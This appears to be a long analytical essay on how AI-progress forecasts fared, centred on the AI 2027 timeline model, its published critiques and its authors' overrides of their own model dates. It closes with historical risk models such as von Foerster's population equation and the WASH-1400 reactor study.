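AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this and other forecasts with the results, including Todd's own forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

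Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in 2025. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, LiveCodeBench Pro uses competition programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
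|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (panel) | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (a separate survey) | 88% | 81% |

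On the first two tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had reached in 2024 or return to the slower rate before that, so he often chose a figure in between. Statisticians recommend this kind of compromise, which they call shrinkage. It made his forecasts worse, though it may still have been reasonable given what he knew. He also misread small gains in test scores. Going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points every year will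 be far too low.

Forecasters erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that people in the separate survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated AI companies' revenue about twofold. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own scenario, AI 2027, overestimated the speed of progress, which was measured at about 65% of the scenario's pace through 2025 and about 75% by July 2026. Todd thinks AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

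Todd's scores cover only about 18 months of unusually fast progress. Anyone who was excited about AI would have done well on most of these questions, even without a good method. The same people would look reckless in a period when progress stalled.

Forecasters surprised by short-term progress have not always revised their long-term dates to match. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions between April 20 and May 11. METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

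The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters said 2047. Both dates are close to the one Cotra's model gave in 2020, but the model gives a much earlier date when it uses the growth observed since then. The experts may have good reasons to expect obstacles that the model leaves out. Still, a forecast for December had nearly come true by May, which is a reason to check whether the 2050 forecast also underestimates the speed of progress.

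### From forecasts of progress to forecasts of risk

In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters disagreed about the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, so neither the worried nor the unworried group has a better record so far. Only some of those questions concerned AI, so a link could still appear as more are settled.

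Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and an AI's forecast of catastrophe would be as hard to check as a person's.

Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress without underestimating the risk by much. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises already thought the relevant kind of AI was likely. Even if they had been certain of it, the product of their figures would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.25%. They mainly doubted that an AI disaster would grow until humanity lost power, and test scores and revenue figures can't settle that. Faster progress could still raise the risk by leaving people less time to make AI safe, but to account for that, the superforecasters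 would have to change their figures for the later premises too.

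## The AI 2027 timeline model, its faults and its authors' overrides

Since April 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo have repeatedly published their models' forecast dates alongside the dates they believed themselves. Outsiders have checked the first model, including its code. Few other AI forecasts have left such a detailed record of how a model's results differed from its builders' beliefs.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people at all mental work by the end of that year. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

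The AI 2027 team chose that year before building its timeline model. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo's median was already about 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, before METR had released its time-horizon data. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at short tasks and mainly needed more training on long ones, and he couldn't name a test that would still be hard for AI after 2027. The team built the model late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the model mainly served to explain their reasoning. It did move Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

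### How the model reached its dates

The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project defines this as an AI as productive as an AI company's programming staff would be if the staff were 30 times as large and everyone on it were as good as the best programmer and worked 30 times as fast.

The simpler of the model's two methods began with AI's time horizon at 80% success, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes. Each forecaster then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and a colleague chose a month and a half. The model calculated how long the horizon would take to reach that length and added a few months for the AI to become cheap to run. It then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

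The result depended heavily on the shape of the growth. Lifland gave a 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to doubling that gets faster and 10% to doubling that slows down. In the steady case, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together is then:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

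In the model, the time horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). It grows without limit as t approaches 45, around the start of 2029, because infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months.

The table shows how this changes the forecast. Its figures are based on 2,000 working hours in a year and leave out the adjustments for cost and for faster research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
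|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and his colleague's estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need differed by a factor of eighty. That difference shifts the forecast arrival date by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and by eight months if the doublings accelerate.

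### titotal's audit

titotal, the blogger who simulated the optimizer's curse, is also a computational physicist, and in June 2025 published a very long critique of the method and its code. One of its main targets was the accelerating curve. Anyone who asks the formula for the time horizon in 2030 gets a complex number, because 1 − t/45 has become negative.

That alone need not be a fault. Lifland expects AI to become better than the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and a curve that reaches infinity is one way to represent this. The problem is that the end date doesn't depend on where AI starts or how far it has to go. A Reddit user had shown this by cutting the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most common arrival date in the simulation was still the middle of 2026, and the median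 was 2035.

A blogger who largely defended the model replied that nobody meant it to start from there. The acceleration is supposed to begin once AI can do useful stretches of work, and a modeller who wanted to start earlier would delay the acceleration. This is a fair answer to the nanoseconds objection, but the test still shows that the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten drove the forecast. In the accelerating case, the end date is the first number divided by the second, so a forecaster who picks both has nearly picked the date.

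The forecasters gave the first of these numbers a range of 2.5 to 9 months. They fixed the second, the reduction in time from each doubling to the next, at 10%, with little explanation. Going from a 15-minute horizon to a ten-year one takes 37 months at 10%, but would take 51 months at 5% and 22 months at 20%.

Their main argument for acceleration was that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. In the interview, Lifland said that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Someone who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over a century needs to improve only a little to do so over five centuries. titotal doubted this, arguing that an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but there are few tutorials for a year-long project, and AI depends heavily on having examples to learn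 from.

Lifland's argument is convincing for tasks that take centuries, but it doesn't show whether doublings already get easier at the task lengths AI has reached. Fithian's later analysis of METR's tasks suggests they get harder, since difficulty rose faster once tasks took more than half an hour.

titotal found that another argument for acceleration worked against it. The forecasters had pointed out that companies used to hold finished models back for months and now release them quickly. But if the delay has shrunk, release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

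The critique also tested the part of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. titotal ran that calculation backwards and found that it implied progress in algorithms was already 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated the increase at 3% to 30%. The "exponential" version of the forecast also included this speed-up, so its horizon grew faster than exponentially. The write-up did not make this clear.

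### The "least bad" model

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, awarded a $500 bounty for finding the errors, and admitted that a graph the team had posted online did not show a typical run of the model. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He had revised the model shortly before the critique appeared. The revision moved its medians to 2029 and 2030 but left a 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. By his account, even someone very confident that time horizons won't accelerate by themselves should put that chance above 10%. He first wrote that the criticisms would not change his median much, then added a note that they might.

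The two sides disagreed most about what to do when there are no data. titotal objected that almost nothing supported the model's structure. Lifland agreed that more evidence would be welcome, but said that nobody could yet get it for every factor that matters. He has a point, since leaving a factor out assumes that its effect is zero. But a guess can be further from the truth than zero, and a model with many guesses can look better supported than it is.

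Lifland also defended publishing a model he knew was flawed. He called it the "least bad" timeline model available and challenged others to do better. Publishing it showed readers where the team's dates came from and gave other people something to correct and build on.

One LessWrong reader objected that a straightforward extrapolation of a trend is evidence in its own right, whereas a curve with many freely chosen parameters mostly reflects what its makers already believed. Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted the parameters to his beliefs to some extent, despite trying not to, and that having so many was a reason to distrust the forecast. He added that the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. Another reader thought the model should count only as a check that the scenario did not contradict known trends.

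The critique is good evidence for one of Lifland's arguments, because titotal could find the faults only after the team published its code and described its method. But calling the model "least bad" only compares it with other models, so a reader who accepts that claim still doesn't know whether the model deserves more weight than a hunch.

Lifland said little about the speed-up from AI research. He had not had time to look into that part of the critique properly, and the size of the effect seemed intuitively reasonable to him.

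### What the rebuild found

Six months later, the largest correction came from that part of the model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole thing with the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median, the old model's accelerating version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The project broke the five-year delay down by cause:

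| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before full automation of coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computation and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year |

Compared with the steady-doubling version, which had predicted September 2028, the delay was a little over three years.

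The first row combines several mistakes. One was an assumption the team hadn't realised it was making. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would also permanently improve twice as fast. But good ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, researchers who suddenly work twice as fast will improve software twice as fast at first, but the rate of improvement will be back where it started once efficiency has doubled.

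The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before full automation. It assigned an AI halfway to full automation half of the eventual speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. If full automation would make research 25 times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would already make it five times as fast. The new model gives much lower figures for this intermediate period. The project traced about half of the difference to a bug and the other half to an overly optimistic method.

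Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The bug and the model's omission of diminishing returns and computation for experiments could all have been found in April 2025. Working through the equations revealed these faults, which waiting for more data about AI would not have done.

Intuition did less well here. The resulting speed-up had seemed reasonable to Lifland, but titotal's backwards calculation had already shown that something in that part of the model was off. Comparing the model with one of its own builders' estimates showed where to look, although titotal had not identified the missing diminishing returns.

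### A model with fewer parameters

The new model was better tested but much more complicated. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counted 33 parameters in it and published a replacement with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He spent about 15 hours on the replacement.

Kwa mainly objected to one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing it could move the date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. It replaced the 10% that titotal had criticised, and it now had a range. Lifland put 90% of his weight on some degree of acceleration, but nobody had found a good way to measure it. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the question, so he built a model that doesn't use them.

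In his model, software efficiency S improves at the rate:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so there are twice as many people per remaining task when AI can do half, and a hundred times as many when it can do 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computation help. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect the AI 2027 model did not include.

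The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa was unsure how steep this curve is. Under his assumptions, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. He also assumed that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, and at that rate the smaller increase takes 2.7 years and the larger one 7.5. As in the toy model, the size of the required increase matters much less when growth is fast.

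Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. Only β and the steepness of the S-curve moved the date much, and both had to be unfavourable to push it past 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

Kwa's result shows that the forecast of the 2030s or earlier does not depend on the disputed acceleration of time horizons. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his parameters from other timeline models and from asking around, so he may have inherited some of their mistakes. He also thought it was probably impossible to test the model on the past, because it is mainly meant to predict AI's effect on research, and AI did very little AI research before 2025.

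### The overrides

Lifland doubted the AI 2027 model when he published it. With his parameters, the model's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030. He could not name a specific factor the model had left out, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes he expected it to contain and had not found. In December 2025 he wrote that he was glad he had done so, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

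Lifland was comparing his old forecast with his new model's output, because it was too early to check either against the actual arrival of a superhuman coder. The rebuild confirmed that the old model contained serious mistakes and that the ones the team found had mostly made its timeline too short, but it could not confirm when a superhuman coder would arrive.

He then adjusted the new model in the same direction, moving its median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He made part of this adjustment because the model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and he thought a shortage of data might slow progress. The rest was again an allowance for unknown mistakes, though smaller than before because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

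Kokotajlo, by contrast, felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years off, and that events would follow the AI 2027 story with a delay of perhaps a year or two. That delay would put full automation in 2028 or early 2029. The model gave late 2029, so the conflict he described was about a year. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, with a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI even in 2050.

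He also mentioned that if the time horizon kept doubling every four months or so, as it had recently, the model would reach full automation in 2030 even without acceleration. But he suspected that the recent pace came from companies rapidly increasing one kind of training, and that they could not keep that increase up for long. He also wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

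Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast earlier once he knew more. By Carlsmith's rule, he should have moved it immediately, unless he also saw a small chance of a large change in the other direction. He decided to wait. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that three months later he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

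Mid-2028 is within the range that Kokotajlo's intuition had suggested in December, but that does not show he should have trusted it. He also had the private information, and a forecaster who already feels that a date is too late may be quicker to accept evidence for an earlier one. Without a record of how he weighed each piece of evidence, nobody can tell how much credit his intuition deserves.

### Three routes to one date

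By the summer, the project had accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute full automation needs.

One of these uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the project measured the gain as uplift minus 1 and assumed that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation would mean an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026.

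The starting figure is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4, but METR's trials had shown how badly programmers can misjudge uplift, and Kokotajlo took 1.04 from the later trial as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to about April 2030. He relied on the surveys more for the rate of growth than for the level. Their estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and he reasoned that a constant tendency to exaggerate could not explain the rise. He still allowed for some bias by choosing a slower rate than the surveys implied.

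The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it fully automated coding, then calculated when it would reach that amount. The method's weakness is that revenue also depends on things like profit margins and how much computation a company uses to serve customers.

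All three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results, and it made him somewhat more confident. He also had a fourth comparison, the pace of real progress, which was roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on what one counted. According to the AI Futures Project, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo adopted the model's median but moved it one month earlier.

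The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. The same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they all knew roughly what date they expected. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he settled his uplift parameters. The project acknowledged that the forecasters might have favoured their existing views without noticing. The measures also overlap, because AI that is better at programming has longer time horizons, gives programmers more uplift and earns more money. If progress in programming slowed, all the forecasts would probably be wrong.

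The measured pace of progress relative to AI 2027 depends on how the scenario's predictions are combined. When Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded the scenario, they averaged over categories of prediction and found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They preferred the 65% figure, but the choice of method alone can shift the expected date by months.

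Lifland again moved his own dates later than the model's, and he repeated that his override of the 2025 model looked right.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the evidence pointed the other way. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the acceleration to which even their most aggressive model had given a very low probability. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story.

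In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. By November 10, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

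They got the new dates partly by filtering the old model's simulated runs. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right. But fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's parameters had progress that fast, which may mean the structure is wrong. The remaining runs could then match the present for the wrong reasons and predict the future poorly.

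The team recognised this problem, examined several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion, and checked its dates against simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's ability to choose and interpret experiments gave the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.

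Most of these estimates depend on information from one company. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which would depart far less from the model's prediction.

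Others disagreed about how much the report should change people's minds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was better at AI research, by a wide margin, than he had realised and was improving faster. He also thought the report ruled out the view that a shortage of computation for experiments would make extra research labour useless, since labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress. But he thought the shortage might still matter later, and became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

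Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were changing their minds too quickly, although he had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings. Companies may have progressed faster partly because they had more computation for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of the speedup. He also pointed out that METR's report covers only AI research. People who expect a long delay between automated AI research and AI that outperforms experts at everything usually have other reasons, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR had not studied those.

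His second objection applies much more to the forecast for white-collar work than to the forecast for AI researchers. The model treats the step between the two as more of the same research, so unexpected evidence about research changes both forecast dates. Measuring Anthropic's research speed can't establish whether the model should be structured this way.

### What the overrides prove

If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, full automation of coding will have come by then too, and these earlier medians will all have been too late:

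| Forecast | Milestone | Model's median | Forecaster's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |

In that case, both of Lifland's overrides will have made the forecast worse, including the one he twice judged to be right. The model with the bug and the impossible curve will have been more accurate than its repaired successor. This could easily happen if its known faults, which made its dates too early, roughly cancelled others that made them too late. If progress stalls instead, Lifland's dates may prove the most accurate in the table.

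Lifland moved dates later because he expected unknown mistakes to make the model too fast on average. The mistakes the team found in 2025 fitted that expectation, but in 2026 the repaired model was apparently too slow. Expecting unknown mistakes is a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025. To move the median, a forecaster also needs a reason to think the mistakes mostly go one way, and a single round of corrections is little evidence of that.

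The case can't show how often intuition beats a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together, use the same equations and read the same evidence, and nearly all their forecasts concern the same few milestones. Many of their published forecasts will therefore be settled at once, and together they will amount to roughly one test. The faults in the 2025 equations are easier to judge, because software research has diminishing returns and the interpolation had a bug regardless of when AI takes over programming.

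## Risk models in other fields that proved right or wrong

Most AI forecasts can't be scored yet, but events have tested several well-known risk models in other fields, including one with a predicted date in November 2026.

### A population equation that reached infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* under which the world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

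A population that grows at a constant rate always takes the same time to double, so it never becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed instead that the growth rate rises with the number of people, because people can communicate and so protect each other from hunger and other dangers. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left before the final date. With 60 years left, the population doubles in 30 years, then in 15, then in 7.5. They fitted this curve to about two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got:

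population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%. The table compares the curve with the World Bank's figures in *Population, Total for World*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
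| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. *Papers on World Population* lists Umpleby's 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's prediction was only 5% too low in 1990, but by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

Actual population growth stayed near 2.1% a year for most of the 1960s and then began to fall, while the formula required it to keep rising. The formula's growth rate overtook the real one in about 1975, so the error was detectable almost twenty years before the formula's total overtook the real population. By 2010 the formula required growth of 6% a year, which is about equal to the highest birth rates ever recorded in any country, before subtracting deaths.

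For most of history, when people could produce more food, more of their children survived. In the twentieth century, couples in much of the world began to have fewer children than they could feed. The two thousand years of data contained hardly any of this behaviour, so the model's good fit showed that the link between resources and births had been stable, but not that it would last.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He found that hyperbolic growth had held only from about 1700 to 2000, and that extending it would now give an infinite population in 2030. He replaced that with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year. His curve already looks doubtful, because the World Bank put the population at 8.22 billion in mid-2025, rising by about 75 million a year. At that pace, the population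 passed his maximum before the end of 2025.

Demographers distrusted the 1960 equation from the start. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that the theory would not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that Coale might ask a physicist to help him with the equations. Coale was right in the end, but for the next three decades he would have struggled to prove it from population totals.

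The exact date was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also did not believe the population would become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation to argue for birth control, to be encouraged by measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026), Rocha recalls from their discussions of the paper that von Foerster wanted to show that past growth could not continue and that people should limit it before the planet did. He therefore treated the impossible result as evidence that something in the system had to change, and something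 did, though the taxes he proposed were not needed.

### The equation's descendants in thinking about AI

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied a similar equation to the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He did this for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the biological anchors report that year.

Roodman showed that standard economic models also lead to infinite output if output can be invested in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, because the economy gets twice as much from twice the inputs. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so each input, which first grew by one unit, now grows by four, from 2 to 6. That triples every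 input and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Most economists had avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate, however rich the world becomes.

Roodman also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, hoping that this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model's median year for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range assumes the model's structure is right.

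He then tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given year and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and output at the next two data points was higher than in over 90%, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. The four data points since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations, so recent growth has been slower than the model predicted. The population equation also overestimated growth in the 1970s.

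Roodman thinks a model that predicts infinite output has left the range in which it is accurate, because some factor that used to be negligible no longer is. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) similarly derives the population curve as an approximation that stops being valid as the population grows large. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up to his model, output shot up and then collapsed. He took his results as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, and thought AI was the most plausible way for growth to speed up again.

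For thousands of years, the time the world economy took to double shrank towards zero, which it would have reached in the early twenty-first century, but around 1960 it stopped shrinking. In *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that more people had meant more inventions, which fed still more people, and that this loop broke when extra wealth no longer led to extra births. AI could close the loop again if money can buy artificial researchers, since a richer world could then have more researchers without more births. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses the fall in birth rates to explain why growth accelerated over ten thousand years but has been steady in the richest countries for the past 150.

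One reader objected that Alexander's graph measured time backwards from 2020, and that if it measured from 2050 or 2100, a straight line would pass close to the recent points and the break would largely disappear. Another graph, which uses the size of the economy instead of the date, still shows the break.

The explanation is more useful than the curve because researchers can check its parts separately. They can measure how much research AI does and what that research costs, and so find out whether wealth is again producing researchers. A good fit to ten thousand years of output can't show this, because those years contain almost no AI research. The accelerating curve in the AI 2027 model also reaches infinity at a fixed date, but only if the cause of the acceleration keeps operating.

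### WASH-1400 and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island

A study of American nuclear reactors gave a much more reassuring answer, and its list of possible accidents turned out better than its probabilities.

Early regulators had little to go on except judgement. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes a rule from the late 1940s that kept people away from a reactor for a distance, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts, or five miles for one 250-megawatt reactor. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the small failures that could lead to it. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic figures, because its engineers and statisticians did not know each other's fields and nobody could think of every route to failure. It kept studying how often individual parts and systems fail,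 but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not managed to build a working model. Meanwhile, regulators made designers protect plants against a set of "credible" accidents. The sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe dominated their planning.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. More than 50 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. They used fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from a small failure and follow what could happen next.

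The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Large pipe ruptures contributed little to this risk compared with small leaks, routine disturbances such as a loss of power, and mistakes by operators and maintenance staff, which happen much more often and can also melt the core. This contradicted the expectations behind years of safety design.

The commission's press release barely mentioned that discovery and focused on reassurance. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. In 1977, after a congressman complained about the study's summary, the commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The panel reported in 1978, and the commission accepted its findings in a policy statement in January 1979. A commission lawyer, also named Lewis, sent that statement to a licensing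 appeal board (Lewis, 1979).

The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It blamed poor data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails 1 time in 1,000. An analyst who treats the failures as independent will estimate that both pumps fail 1 time in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other pump, both fail about 1 time in 10,000, so the estimate is about a hundred times too low even though the figure for each pump was correct.

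The panel also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticism, and that the executive summary made reactors look safer than the main report justified. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. But the panel praised the method and considered WASH-1400 the most complete picture of reactor accidents available. The commission also supported wider use of such calculations.

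Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a routine fault stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. The accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error, without any large pipe breaking. WASH-1400 had ranked all three kinds of event high.

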